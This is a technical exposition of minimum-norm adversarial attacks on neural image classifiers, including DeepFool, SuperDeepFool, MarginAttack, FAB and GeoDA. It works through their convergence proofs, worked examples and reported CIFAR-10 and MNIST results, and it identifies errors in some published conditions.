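Alexandr and colleagues do this for small networks whose hidden units raise their sums to a fixed power instead of applying ReLU. The conditions for a stationary point are then polynomial equations. Their method finds all the solutions, discards those that are not real, since they correspond to no actual input, and keeps the one closest to the input. For an input in general position, a typical ellipse has four solutions and a circle has two. A network with ten input variables and one layer of at least ten units that cube their sums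 typically has 3,069. Most solutions are not real, but the method still has to compute them. In tests on networks with eight input variables, it took less than six seconds per input on average.

For a ReLU network, the equations are linear on each region, and each flat piece of the boundary has at most one stationary point. The difficulty then comes from the number of pieces.

### What can prevent each kind of convergence

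Vanishing gradients can stop an attack from reaching the boundary. At the centre of the ellipse, the gradient of g is zero, so an attack that follows the gradient cannot leave the input. The two-unit network has a whole region where the gradient is zero. *Understanding the geometry of deep learning with decision boundary volume* (2026) links vanishingly small gradients in trained networks to regions far from the decision boundary. This is a problem for attacks because they start at the input and need the gradient most when the boundary is distant. Zhang and colleagues also expect uninformative gradients mainly away from the boundary, and start their attack from a random point near the input to avoid them.

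For this reason, proofs of boundary convergence usually assume that the gradient stays above some minimum size. *SuperDeepFool* (Abdollahpoorrostam, Abroshan and Moosavi-Dezfooli, 2023) makes this assumption in its proof for DeepFool, an attack that steps repeatedly to a linear approximation of the boundary. The paper notes that its result does not show whether the perturbation is perpendicular to the boundary.

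A small shift of the starting point can also change where an attack ends. For example, an attack might take very small steps against the gradient of g and stop at the ellipse. If it starts at (0.1, 0), the gradient has no vertical component, so the attack moves along the horizontal axis to (2, 0) and measures a distance of 1.9, although the boundary distance is 1.00. If it starts at (0.1, 0.01), the vertical component grows much faster than the horizontal one, and the attack ends at about (0.32, 0.99). This point is not stationary, but the measured distance of 1.00 is close to the boundary distance of 0.99.

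Stopping as soon as the class changes prevents stationary convergence, because the attack takes no further steps to shorten or straighten its perturbation. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) makes this criticism of DeepFool, which "has no incentive to provide a solution close to" the original input. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, who introduced DeepFool, acknowledge that it may miss the optimal perturbation, though they found its perturbations to be very small in practice.

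Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues measured both defects on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. If a perturbation is the shortest possible, shrinking it even slightly should restore the original class. Many DeepFool perturbations still changed the class after shrinking, and the success rate dropped sharply only at about 90% of the original length. They then rescaled the perturbations to end exactly on the boundary and measured the cosine of the angle between each perturbation and the boundary's normal. The cosines did not cluster around 1, so a large part of the error was in the direction, which rescaling cannot correct.

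To reach a stationary point, an attack has to keep moving after it first meets the boundary. HopSkipJumpAttack, which needs only the predicted labels, returns to the boundary after every step. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, prove that an idealised version with access to the gradient converges to a stationary point. The Carlini–Wagner attack instead minimises the perturbation's length plus a penalty for failing to change the class. *Detection of Iterative Adversarial Attacks via Counter Attack* (Rottmann, Maag and colleagues, 2020) proves that one form of this attack, if successful, converges to a stationary point on the boundary, but notes that in practice this point is not guaranteed to be close to the nearest part of the boundary.

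Some attacks deliberately aim beyond the boundary by requiring the new class to win by a margin κ, which moves the target from g = 0 to g = −κ. From the centre of the ellipse, the shortest perturbation that reaches this target has length √(1 + κ), so a margin of 0.21 lengthens it from 1 to 1.1. Strictly speaking, such an attack does not even converge to the boundary. Zhang and colleagues use a small margin of this kind to ensure that the final input has the wrong class, whereas DeepFool lengthens its final perturbation by 2%. In either case, a binary search along the segment back to the original input removes the excess length. With a required margin, however, the direction may remain slightly wrong, because the nearest point of the shifted surface may lie in a different direction from the input than the nearest point of the boundary.

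Convergence to the nearest point is harder, since the boundary may have several pieces or bends, each with its own closest point. *BOSH* (2019) ran Sign-OPT, an attack that uses only predicted labels, from about 400 random starting points on an MNIST network. The final ℓ2 distances ranged from 1.36 to 1.55, so a poor starting point could lead to a distance 14% larger than the best one found. The paper attributes the spread to Sign-OPT moving only along the boundary, whereas Carlini–Wagner can also move through the regions on either side.

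Larger gaps also occur. *Investigating Decision Boundaries of Trained Neural Networks* describes an image from a 2019 comparison of adversarial examples with the closest boundary points. Minimising a loss function produced an adversarial example at distance 0.494, while a direct search for the boundary found a point at 0.178. The second figure is only an upper bound on the distance to the boundary.

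The nearest boundary point can also change abruptly. As the input moves down the vertical axis through the centre of the ellipse, its nearest point jumps from (0, 1) to (0, −1), although its distance to the boundary changes continuously. *Exploring and Exploiting Decision Boundary Dynamics for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) describes the same kind of jump for a fixed input when training moves the boundary. The paper therefore follows a locally closest point, which can move smoothly for longer than the globally closest one.

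Proofs of nearest-point convergence avoid these problems by restricting the boundary or the starting point. *GeoDA* (2020) assumes that the boundary has bounded curvature and that the input is closer to it than the radius of curvature. Zhang and colleagues prove that their attack converges to a local optimum once an iterate is close enough to it and no other optimum is nearby. If that optimum is the nearest boundary point, the measured distance converges to the boundary distance, but the theorem does not guarantee that the attack starts near that point.

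## DeepFool: stepping to a linear approximation of the boundary

For an affine classifier, a single calculation gives the nearest boundary point. DeepFool repeats this calculation on a network. At each iteration, it approximates the class scores linearly around the current point and moves to the nearest point where another class's approximate score equals the original class's. In experiments by Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, it usually changed the predicted class in fewer than three iterations.

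Researchers still use DeepFool to measure worst-case robustness. *Retina gap junctions support the robust perception by warping neural representational geometries* (2026) applies it to adversarially trained models and to models that filter or compress their input images.

### The algorithm for two classes

Suppose the sign of a single score f decides the class, so the decision boundary is f = 0. DeepFool works as follows:

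1. Start at the input, x₀ = x.
2. Compute the score f(xᵢ) and the gradient ∇f(xᵢ).
3. Move to xᵢ₊₁ = xᵢ − f(xᵢ) ∇f(xᵢ) / ‖∇f(xᵢ)‖².
4. If f(xᵢ₊₁) has the same sign as f(x₀), go back to step 2. Otherwise stop.
5. Add up all the steps to get r, and return (1 + η)r, with η = 0.02.

The move in step 3 has length |f(xᵢ)| / ‖∇f(xᵢ)‖, which is the ℓ2 distance formula for affine classifiers with the gradient in place of the weights.

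If f is affine, the first step reaches the nearest boundary point, which is (1.8, 2.4) in the earlier example with f = 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 15 and the input (3, 4). Moosavi Dezfooli (2019), in *Geometry of adversarial robustness of deep networks*, counts reaching the boundary exactly as a change of class. DeepFool then multiplies the perturbation by 1 + η, which moves the point past the boundary to (1.776, 2.368), where the score is −0.2. The returned perturbation has length 2.04, slightly more than the distance of 2 to the boundary.

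### The algorithm for many classes

With many classes, each iteration begins by estimating the distance to every rival's tie with the original class c:

dₖ = (f_c(xᵢ) − fₖ(xᵢ)) / ‖∇f_c(xᵢ) − ∇fₖ(xᵢ)‖.

DeepFool picks the rival class k with the smallest dₖ and moves that far against the gradient of f_c − fₖ. This approximates the region of class c by a polyhedron with one flat face per rival and steps to the nearest face. DeepFool recomputes the polyhedron after each step and stops as soon as the model predicts any class other than c. It stretches the perturbation by the same factor as before.

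Each step needs the gradient of every class's score, which means ten gradients for CIFAR-10 and a thousand for the usual ImageNet classes, unless the attacker considers only some of the rival classes. With these gradients, the attack can move toward a class other than the runner-up when that class's boundary appears closer. Melamed, Yehudai and Shamir (2024), in *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks*, brought this kind of choice back for fixed-budget attacks, which had usually picked target classes by the classifier's confidence. Their method chooses targets by assuming that the scores are almost linear near the input. On CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, it succeeded on every input where AutoAttack did and on some where AutoAttack failed, and it ran five times faster.

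The choice of rival can still be wrong, because it depends on slopes at one point. Suppose the input is a single number x, starting at 0, and the score differences are f₁ − f₂ = 1 − x and f₁ − f₃ = 1.2 − x − x². The estimated distances are 1 for class 2 and 1.2 for class 3, so DeepFool steps toward class 2 and reaches x = 1, where class 3 already has the highest score. The attack stops with a measured distance of 1, before the stretch, although the boundary with class 3 is only 0.70 from the start.

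Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues describe the procedure as greedy. Each step is the shortest from the current iterate to the linearized boundary, but the sum of the steps is not guaranteed to be the shortest perturbation that takes the original input across the true boundary.

For other norms, DeepFool computes each step with the corresponding dual norm and best direction. Under ℓ1, each step changes one input value, so three steps change at most three values.

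### Newton's method with one equation and many unknowns

Newton's method finds a zero of a function of one variable by following the tangent line to where it crosses zero, which gives the update x − f(x)/f′(x). DeepFool's two-class update applies the same method to f(x) = 0 when x has n coordinates.

The linear approximation at xᵢ is zero wherever a step r satisfies

f(xᵢ) + ∇f(xᵢ)·r = 0.

The linearized equation f(xᵢ) + ∇f(xᵢ)ᵀr = 0 is one equation in n unknowns, so a hyperplane of steps r solves it, and Newton's method requires a rule for choosing among them. The natural rule is to take the shortest step, which is parallel to the gradient, so r = −t∇f(xᵢ) for some number t. Substituting this gives t = f(xᵢ)/‖∇f(xᵢ)‖², and the resulting r is DeepFool's step. When n = 1, it reduces to the usual Newton step, r = −f(xᵢ)/f′(xᵢ).

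With many classes, each DeepFool step is a Newton step on the difference between the original class's score and a chosen rival's. This is not quite Newton's method for the logit margin, because the chosen rival may not be the runner-up and may change between iterations.

Numerical analysts knew this method long before adversarial examples were studied. Walker and Watson (1990), in *Least-Change Secant Update Methods for Underdetermined Systems*, call it the normal flow algorithm and use it to find points on curves defined by equations. They proved that it converges to a solution if the function's value at the starting point is small enough and its gradient varies smoothly and stays bounded away from zero. When the gradient is Lipschitz, meaning it changes by at most a fixed multiple of the distance moved, the error after each step is at most a constant times the square of the previous error.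 They believed other researchers had long taken such a result for granted without publishing it.

Walker and Watson also point out that each DeepFool step is perpendicular to the level set through the current iterate, the surface on which f has the same value as at that iterate. A shortest perturbation must be perpendicular to the boundary f = 0 at the point where it meets it. DeepFool's first step is perpendicular to the level set through the input, and its later steps are perpendicular to level sets in between. If these surfaces are not parallel, the sum of the steps is generally not perpendicular to the boundary.

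Polyak and Tremba (2017), in *Solving underdetermined nonlinear equations by Newton-like method*, say they cannot guarantee that their method finds the solution closest to the starting point, and they list an algorithm that would do so as future research.

### A run on an ellipse

The ellipse from the previous section shows the speed of the method and the error in its direction. Let f = x²/4 + y² − 1, which is positive outside the ellipse and has gradient (x/2, 2y). The method starts outside the ellipse, at (2, 1).

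| Steps taken | Iterate | f | Gradient | Length of the next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (2, 1) | 1 | (1, 2) | 0.447 |
| 1 | (1.8, 0.6) | 0.17 | (0.9, 1.2) | 0.113 |
| 2 | (1.732, 0.509) | 0.0094 | (0.866, 1.019) | 0.0070 |
| 3 | (1.727, 0.504) | 0.00003 | (0.864, 1.008) | 0.00003 |

The iterates converge to about (1.727, 0.504), at distance 0.566 from the input. The nearest boundary point is (1.665, 0.554), at distance 0.558. The perturbation meets the ellipse about 12 degrees off perpendicular, and the measured distance is 1.5% longer than the true distance.

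The score never becomes negative. This f is convex, so its graph lies above each tangent plane, and f is still slightly positive where the tangent plane reaches zero. In exact arithmetic, the iterates approach the ellipse without crossing it, so the test in step 4 never ends the loop.

The final stretch solves this problem. Lengthening the limiting perturbation by 2% moves the point to (1.722, 0.494), where f is −0.015. However, the perturbation is then 0.577 long, 3.5% more than the distance to the boundary. An attack that tested the stretched point after every step could have stopped after two steps.

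### When the steps converge

Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues state a convergence result for the two-class update, applied repeatedly without the stopping rule. It makes three assumptions about a ball of radius ε around the input:

- The gradient of f is β-Lipschitz: between any two points, it changes by at most β times the distance between them.
- The length of the gradient is at least ζ > 0 throughout the ball.
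- The ball contains a point of the decision boundary.

The proposition then says that if ε < (ζ/β)², the iterates converge to a point on the boundary.

The core of the proof is a bound on how fast the steps shrink. A β-Lipschitz gradient limits the error of a linear approximation:

|f(y) − f(x) − ∇f(x)·(y − x)| ≤ (β/2)‖y − x‖².

Let sₙ be the length of the nth step, from xₙ₋₁ to xₙ. DeepFool picks this step so that the linear approximation at xₙ₋₁ equals zero at xₙ. All that remains of f(xₙ) is the approximation error, so

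|f(xₙ)| ≤ (β/2)sₙ².

The next step has length |f(xₙ)| / ‖∇f(xₙ)‖, and the gradient is at least ζ long. Therefore

sₙ₊₁ ≤ (β/2ζ) sₙ².

Each step's length is at most a constant times the square of the previous step's length. In the run on the ellipse, the lengths fell from 0.447 to 0.113, then 0.0070, then 0.00003.

The stated radius, however, cannot be right. ζ is a change in score per unit of length, and β is a change in score per unit of length squared, so ζ/β is a length. The condition compares ε, which is also a length, with the square of ζ/β, which is an area, so whether it holds depends on the units. If ζ/β is 0.1 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, the condition requires ε below 0.01. On a scale from 0 to 255, ζ/β becomes 25.5 and the condition allows any ε up to 650, which is 2.55 on the original scale, even though DeepFool visits the same images in both cases. The error enters the published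 proof where it replaces one factor of sₙ with a multiple of ε, which does not follow from the bound. The proof also does not show that the iterates stay inside the ball, where the assumptions hold.

A sound condition follows from the squared bound. Let s be the length of the first step and define

h = βs/(2ζ),

which has no units. The second step is at most hs, the third at most h³s and the fourth at most h⁷s. If h < 1, the total distance travelled is at most

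s(1 + h + h³ + h⁷ + …) ≤ s/(1 − h).

If s/(1 − h) is no larger than the radius of the ball, no iterate leaves the ball, so the gradient bounds apply at every step. The steps have a finite total length, so the iterates converge. Since |f(xₙ)| is at most (β/2)sₙ², which tends to zero, the limit lies on the boundary. This proves that there is a boundary point within s/(1 − h) of the input, without assuming that the ball contains one.

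Polyak and Tremba give nearly the same condition, but with the starting score divided by ζ instead of the length of the first step. They present it as a small extension of an older theorem by Mysovskikh.

The ellipse run satisfies the sharper form of the condition, which uses the full sum in place of s/(1 − h). Within 0.7 of (2, 1), β is 2 and the gradient norm is at least 1.11. The first step of 0.447 gives h = 0.40, so by the full sum the total distance travelled is at most 0.66, which is less than 0.7.

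The original proposition can also be repaired. If there is a boundary point within ε of the input and ε < ζ/β, the first step is shorter than 1.5ε and h is below 0.75. The iterates then stay within 6ε of the input, so it is enough for the two gradient bounds to hold in a ball of that radius.

Trained networks often do not meet such conditions. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues measured curvature at CIFAR-10 inputs by dividing the size of the second derivatives by the length of the gradient. The average was 74 for an ordinarily trained network and 1.7 for one trained on examples from their own attack. β/ζ is at least as large as this ratio at any point in the ball. As a rough guide, h < 1 then requires a first step shorter than 2/74, or 0.027, on the ordinary network. The median distance their attack found for such a network was 0.09. The theorem therefore does not explain why DeepFool succeeds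 quickly on such networks in practice.

The gradients of ReLU networks jump between regions, so no finite β exists for a ball that contains such a jump. Pinta (2025), in *A Newton-type Method for Non-smooth Under-determined Systems of Equations*, proves that for functions with kinks, if the method starts close enough to the solution set, its distance to that set shrinks by a factor that itself tends to zero. One assumption is that the nearest solution changes at a limited rate as the starting point moves. A boundary with a corner violates this assumption, because the nearest point can jump from one side of the corner to the other. ReLU networks usually have corners in the boundary as well as kinks in the score, so the theorem usually does not cover them.

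### Undefined steps and overshooting

At the centre of the ellipse, where the gradient is zero, the update divides by zero and DeepFool has no first step to take.

If DeepFool starts slightly off-centre, the step is defined but far too long. At (0.1, 0) the gradient is (0.05, 0) and the score is −0.9975, so the linear approximation reaches zero only after a move of 19.95. DeepFool jumps to (20.05, 0), where the class has changed, and stops. The boundary is only 1.00 away, so the measured distance is about 20 times too large. *Understanding the geometry of deep learning with decision boundary volume* describes network gradients that are very small far from the boundary. A Newton step can overshoot in the same way wherever this happens.

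The gradient does not have to be close to zero for this to happen. Consider a classifier with one input value and the score

- f(x) = x + 1 for x above 0.5,
- f(x) = 3x for x between −0.5 and 0.5,
- f(x) = x − 1 for x below −0.5.

A ReLU network with three hidden units can compute this function exactly. The function's slope is never less than 1, and its only boundary point is x = 0.

From x = 1, the score is 2 and the slope is 1, so DeepFool moves 2 to the left and lands at −1. The class has changed, so the attack stops. It gives a distance of 2, or 2.04 after the stretch, but the true distance to the boundary is 1. The estimate is too large because the linear approximation uses only the slope at x = 1, and the slope is steeper between the input and the boundary.

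Without the stopping rule, the iterates would alternate between −1 and 1 forever. But from any start within 0.5 of the boundary, a single step lands exactly on it.

The error can be arbitrarily large. If the middle piece has slope 19 and the outer pieces are x + 9 and x − 9, the first step from x = 1 has length 10, although the boundary is only 1 away from that point.

Rounding off the corners of the first function makes it a counterexample to the published proposition. Let the slope fall evenly from 3 to 1 as |x| goes from 0.45 to 0.55. The gradient is then Lipschitz with β = 20, ζ is still 1, and the values at x = 1 and x = −1 are unchanged, so the steps still alternate between them. If we measure x in units a thousand times smaller, the input is at 1,000 and the boundary at 0, while ζ/β is 50 and its square is 2,500. A ball of radius 1,001 around the input contains the boundary and meets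 every condition of the proposition, yet the iterates never converge. The condition on h correctly excludes this case because the first step gives h = 20 in any units.

Shorter steps would prevent the cycle. Polyak and Tremba multiply each Newton step by ζ²/(β|f|) whenever that factor is below 1, and prove that the method reaches a solution from any starting point if the gradient bounds hold everywhere. For the rounded function, in the original units, the first step shrinks from 2 to 0.05, and the method may need up to 78 shortened steps before it can take full ones. Since β and ζ are rarely known for a network, Polyak and Tremba also describe a version that adjusts the step size according to how much the score actually falls. DeepFool always takes the full step, which makes it fast but can make it overshoot.

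### Overshoot and direction in trained networks

The previous section described two defects of DeepFool: it stops beyond the boundary and meets it at an angle. Both were found in tests on a ResNet-18, an 18-layer image network, with CIFAR-10 images. In further measurements, Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues showed how much each defect matters.

To measure the overshoot, they added a line search from DeepFool's end point back towards the input. It shortened the perturbations on all four CIFAR-10 networks they tried:

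| Network | DeepFool | DeepFool with line search | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinarily trained | 0.19 | 0.16 | 16% |
| Adversarially trained, first | 1.02 | 0.87 | 15% |
| Adversarially trained, second | 1.73 | 1.40 | 19% |
| Adversarially trained, third | 1.36 | 1.13 | 17% |

A stretch of 2% can account for only a small part of these reductions. Most of the excess must come from the steps themselves landing well beyond the boundary, as in the ReLU example. A line search takes little compute because it needs the network's predictions but no gradients, so there is little reason to report a DeepFool distance without one.

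The direction varied much more between networks. The group computed the cosine of the angle between each perturbation and the gradient at its end point, which is ideally 1. It was 0.89 for LeNet, a small early convolutional network, but 0.14 (an angle of about 82 degrees) for the ResNet-18 and 0.21 (about 78 degrees) for a larger residual network. If the boundary were flat, a perturbation with a cosine of 0.14 would be about seven times as long as necessary.

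That figure probably exaggerates the error in length. DeepFool's end point often lies beyond the boundary, and on a strongly curved network the gradient there may differ from the gradient at the crossing. The group's angle test avoids this problem because it is done on the boundary itself, and it also showed a large error in direction.

DeepFool can distort comparisons between networks because it overestimates distances much more for some than for others. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 with and without max-pooling, a layer that keeps only the largest value in each small patch. DeepFool's median distance was 0.90 with max-pooling and 0.40 without. Their own attack, which adds a correction to DeepFool's direction, found shorter perturbations, with medians of 0.21 and 0.16. Max-pooling therefore appeared to more than double the network's robustness when measured with DeepFool,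 but to increase it by only about a third when measured with their attack.

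## Attacks that also pull back towards the input

Nothing in DeepFool keeps the total perturbation short. Later attacks alternate DeepFool's steps with a second move that shortens the perturbation or turns it towards the boundary's normal. In ℓ2, the two moves correspond to the two conditions for a stationary boundary point. DeepFool's steps bring the score difference to zero, and the second move makes the perturbation perpendicular to the boundary.

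### SuperDeepFool

Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues call their version SuperDeepFool. Let r be the current perturbation of the input x, and let g be the gradient of the score f at x + r. The second move projects r onto g:

r ← (r·g / ‖g‖²) g.

The new perturbation is the shortest one from x to the hyperplane through x + r perpendicular to the gradient g. If x + r lies on the boundary, this hyperplane is tangent to the boundary there. The move multiplies the length of r by cos θ, where θ is the angle between r and the line along g, so it never lengthens the perturbation and leaves r unchanged only when r is parallel to g.

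One round of this improves the earlier DeepFool run on the ellipse x²/4 + y² = 1, which started from (2, 1):

| Stage | Point | Length of the perturbation | Angle to the gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFool reaches the ellipse | (1.727, 0.504) | 0.566 | 12° |
| Projection | (1.640, 0.579) | 0.554 | 5° |
| DeepFool returns to the ellipse | (1.636, 0.575) | 0.559 | 5° |
| Nearest boundary point | (1.665, 0.554) | 0.558 | 0° |

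The projection ends slightly short of the ellipse, so DeepFool has to run again to reach it. The perturbation is then 0.3% longer than the distance to the boundary, down from 1.5%.

The attack's variants, written SDF(m, n), take m DeepFool steps and then n projections in each round. SDF(∞, 1) repeats DeepFool steps until the class changes and then projects once. With more than two classes, the projection uses the gradient of a score difference that depends on which class DeepFool reached.

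Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues compared the variants on CIFAR-10. The distances below come from a small convolutional network, and the cosines come from a ResNet-18. Each cosine is of the angle between the final perturbation and the gradient at its end point, and should ideally be 1.

| Attack | Median ℓ2 distance | Gradient computations | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | 0.15 | 14 | 0.14 |
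| SDF(1, 1) | 0.13 | 22 | 0.63 |
| SDF(1, 3) | 0.14 | 26 | 0.61 |
| SDF(3, 1) | 0.11 | 30 | 0.70 |
| SDF(∞, 1) | 0.10 | 32 | 0.72 |

SDF(∞, 1) cut the median by a third but used a little over twice as many gradients. Extra projections did not help. The group suspects that repeated projections undo some of the progress towards the boundary, since each one shortens the perturbation regardless of the class.

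The improvement was larger on other networks. On an ordinarily trained ImageNet network, the median fell from 0.31 to 0.09, with 37 gradients instead of 23. On an MNIST network trained for robustness, it fell from 5.31 to 1.37, with 52 gradients instead of 43. A slower attack found a median of 1.26 on the MNIST network, so SuperDeepFool still overestimated the distance there.

A final line search shortened SuperDeepFool's perturbations by 2% to 10%, compared with 15% to 19% for DeepFool. The second move therefore corrects most of the overshoot as well as much of the error in direction.

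The attack stops as soon as a projected point has a new class, which limits how much it can correct the direction. If the region of the original class is convex, every tangent hyperplane lies outside it, so the first projection from the boundary ends the run. A line search can then remove the excess length, but not the remaining error in direction.

### What the projection is proved to do

According to the second proposition in the SuperDeepFool paper, if projections are repeated with no DeepFool steps between them, the perturbations either approach the direction of the gradient or shrink to zero (the trivial solution).

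The proof uses the cosine rule for the lengths, which gives the length after i projections as the starting length times cos θ₀ cos θ₁ … cos θᵢ₋₁. If the angles do not tend to zero, infinitely many exceed some fixed positive angle. Infinitely many factors are then below a fixed number less than 1, so the product tends to zero.

Repeated projection can converge to the trivial limit, a zero perturbation. For example, let f = 1 + x² − y² with the input at the origin. The boundary is y² = 1 + x², and its nearest points are (0, 1) and (0, −1). Starting from the boundary point (0.75, 1.25), the perturbation meets the gradient at the same angle, 62°, at every projection, so each projection multiplies its length by 0.47. Five projections shrink it from 1.46 to 0.03. Alternating projections with DeepFool steps prevents the collapse here. One DeepFool step after the first projection leads to (−0.06,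 1.07), close to the nearest boundary point (0, 1).

This example depends on the gradient being zero at the input. If the gradient is non-zero there and Lipschitz, successive angles shrink so quickly near the input that the product of the cosines stays above zero. The perturbation can then collapse only if it is exactly perpendicular to the gradient at some stage.

Even without a collapse, the proposition does not guarantee that the limit lies on the decision boundary, because other level sets of f also have points where the perturbation is parallel to the gradient. DeepFool's convergence result shows that the limit is on the boundary, but not that the perturbation is parallel to the gradient there. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues acknowledge that they have local guarantees for each move separately but none for alternating between them.

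### MarginAttack

Zhang and colleagues prove a result about the alternation between the two moves in their MarginAttack, restoration and projection. In ℓ2, the restoration move is a DeepFool step multiplied by a factor α of at most 1. In ℓ∞, it changes every input value by the same amount, in the direction given by the sign of the gradient for that value.

MarginAttack's projection move combines a pull towards the input with a correction along the gradient. In the version that worked better for ℓ2, the correction cancels the pull's first-order effect on the score difference, so the point moves along the tangent plane of the current level set. SuperDeepFool moves directly to the point on that plane nearest to the input, whereas MarginAttack takes smaller and smaller moves. In the ℓ2 experiments, the size of the kth move was proportional to 1/√k. For ℓ∞, MarginAttack instead uses a correction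 that makes each move shorten the perturbation by roughly a set fraction.

The theorem states that the iterates converge to a local optimum x\*, meaning a point that solves the minimum-norm problem among nearby points. It has nine assumptions, which fall into six groups:

| Assumption | Can a trained network be expected to meet it? |
|---|---|
| Near x\*, the gradient's length stays between two positive limits, and the slope along a restoration move keeps at least a fixed fraction of its initial value. | Plausibly, because the score difference changes sign there, but the architecture does not guarantee it. |
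| The gradient may jump near x\*, but its direction must be continuous at x\* itself. | Yes for smooth networks, and for ReLU networks if x\* lies inside one affine region. No if x\* is a corner of the boundary. |
| The boundary is not "too concave": it does not bend around the input more tightly than the sphere centred on the input that touches it. | Yes in ℓ2 at a smooth local optimum, apart from borderline cases. |
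| The neighbourhood contains no other optimum. | Yes, if x\* is isolated and the neighbourhood is small enough. |
| Some iterate has already entered the neighbourhood. | Unknown, because this depends on the start and on the boundary farther away. |
| The restoration factor α is constant and below a limit, and the projection moves shrink towards zero. | The user chooses these, but the network determines the limit on α. |

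The proof tracks two errors, the score difference and the sideways distance to x\*. Each restoration move reduces the score difference by at least a fixed fraction, and each projection move changes it by at most a multiple of that move's size. The score difference therefore tends to zero as the projection moves shrink. Each projection move also reduces the sideways distance to x\* by a fraction proportional to the move's size.

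The sideways distance reaches zero only if the sizes of the projection moves add up to infinity, as they do for 1/√k. The theorem's condition, as printed, only sets an upper limit on the sizes, so it allows moves of size zero, which would not pull the attack towards the input.

The limit on α is a more serious problem. The constants in the proof make this limit at most α times a number that depends on the network, so choosing a smaller α does not help. With the experiments' ℓ2 settings, the condition can hold only if the gradient's direction turns, relative to x\*, by less than 1/(4n) radians per unit of distance, where n is the number of input values. For MNIST, that means a radius of curvature above 3,136, while most of the distances MarginAttack measured on MNIST were between 1 and 2. The ℓ2 experiments also used α = 1, which the theorem excludes.

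The gradient's direction is constant within each affine region of a ReLU network, so the theorem can apply to an attack's final steps, once the attack has entered the region that contains x\*.

The method worked well in practice with far looser settings. During the first ten restoration moves, Zhang and colleagues compared rival classes as DeepFool does, and they dropped the projection from the last 20 moves to make sure the class changed. On MNIST, MarginAttack found a class-changing perturbation of ℓ2 length at most 1.41 for 66.3% of the images, compared with 44.9% for DeepFool. On a batch of 200 CIFAR-10 images, MarginAttack took 51 seconds and DeepFool took 21.

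### FAB and following the boundary

The fast adaptive boundary attack (FAB), from *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, pulls towards the input within each step. It approximates the boundary with a hyperplane at the current iterate, finds the points on the hyperplane nearest to the iterate and to the original input, and moves to a weighted average of the two. The weight on the point nearest to the original input is the iterate's distance to the hyperplane divided by the sum of the iterate's and the original input's distances, capped at 0.1 in the MNIST and CIFAR-10 experiments. If these distances are 0.02 and 0.5, the weight is 0.04. The pull weakens near the boundary because the linear approximation is reliable only near the iterate. Whenever the class changes, FAB moves 10% of the way back to the original input and continues. At the end, it refines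 the best result with a short search along the segment to the original input. FAB accounts for pixel limits when it computes the nearest points, whereas DeepFool clips afterwards. Across six MNIST and CIFAR-10 models with five ℓ2 budgets each, average robust accuracy was 56.1% under DeepFool and 36.4% under FAB with ten starts, so DeepFool had missed many short perturbations. FAB has no convergence theorem like MarginAttack's. Multiplying all the logits by a constant does not affect FAB, whereas very large logits can make the gradient of the cross-entropy loss vanish numerically. On one CIFAR-10 model with such logits, robust accuracy was 90.2% under PGD and 0.3% under FAB.

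The attack in *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation* (Brendel, Rauber and colleagues, 2019) starts at a distant input of another class, which in the experiments was the closest such image in the data. It finds the boundary by binary search along the segment to the original input, then follows the boundary towards that input. Each step minimises the remaining distance subject to three constraints: the new point must lie on the linearised boundary, respect the pixel limits and stay within a set radius of the current point, where the linear approximation should still hold. The method avoids the regions far from the boundary where gradients may be uninformative. On an adversarially trained MNIST network, it gave a median ℓ2 distance of 1.15, compared with 3.24 for the Carlini–Wagner attack. On an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, the medians were almost equal, at 0.72 and 0.75.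 The attack can still end at a local minimum, and the starting point influences which one. When the group used one run with one setting instead of five runs with each of eight settings, the results worsened by 15% to 19%. Reducing the number of settings alone worsened them by only 4%.

### GeoDA: convergence from labels alone

SuperDeepFool, MarginAttack, FAB and the attack by Brendel and colleagues all need gradients. *GeoDA* describes an attack that sees only the predicted class and estimates the boundary's normal by sampling:

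1. Find a boundary point by binary search between the input and an input of another class.
2. Add random Gaussian noise to the boundary point many times and query the class of each result.
3. Average the noise vectors, reversing the sign of those that leave the original class unchanged. If the boundary is locally flat, the components along it tend to cancel, and the average points along the normal.
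4. Return to the original input, search in that direction for a new boundary point, and repeat from step 2.

Like SuperDeepFool's projection, step 4 replaces the perturbation's direction with the boundary's normal. The paper proves that, with unlimited queries, the measured ℓ2 distance converges to the boundary distance r if κr < 1, where κ is the curvature of the boundary. This condition means that the input is closer to the boundary than the boundary's radius of curvature, R = 1/κ.

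The proof models the boundary as part of a circle. Let θₜ be the angle between the search direction in round t and the direction of the nearest boundary point, and let rₜ be the distance to the boundary along the search direction. The normal at the new boundary point runs through the circle's centre, and the law of sines gives

sin θₜ₊₁ = (rₜ/R) sin θₜ.

As long as rₜ is less than R, the direction improves in every round. For example, suppose the input is inside a circle of radius 2, at a distance of 1 from the edge, and the first search direction is 30° off the shortest path to the edge. The measured distances in the first three rounds are then 1.070, 1.018 and 1.005, with angles of 30°, 16° and 8°.

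The excess length falls to about a quarter, or (r/R)², of its previous value each time. The published rate, r²(R − r)/(R²(R + r)), is a twelfth here. The paper's derivation mixes two diagrams, placing the input inside the circle in one equation and outside it in another. Using either position consistently gives (r/R)², so the attack still converges, but more slowly than the published rate implies.

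### Why curvature matters

If the boundary bends around the input, the condition κr < 1 holds automatically at the nearest point, apart from borderline cases, but it can fail if the boundary bends away. Suppose the input lies outside a circle of radius 1, at a distance of 2 from it. If GeoDA starts with a direction 1° off, the next direction is about 2° off on the other side, then 4°, and so on. Once the error exceeds 19.5°, the search line misses the circle.

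A smaller move towards the input avoids this. Suppose an attack moves only a fraction β of the way along the tangent plane towards the point nearest to the input. Close to the nearest boundary point, each round then multiplies the sideways error by approximately

- 1 − β(1 + r/R) where the boundary bends away from the input,
- 1 − β(1 − r/R) where it bends around the input.

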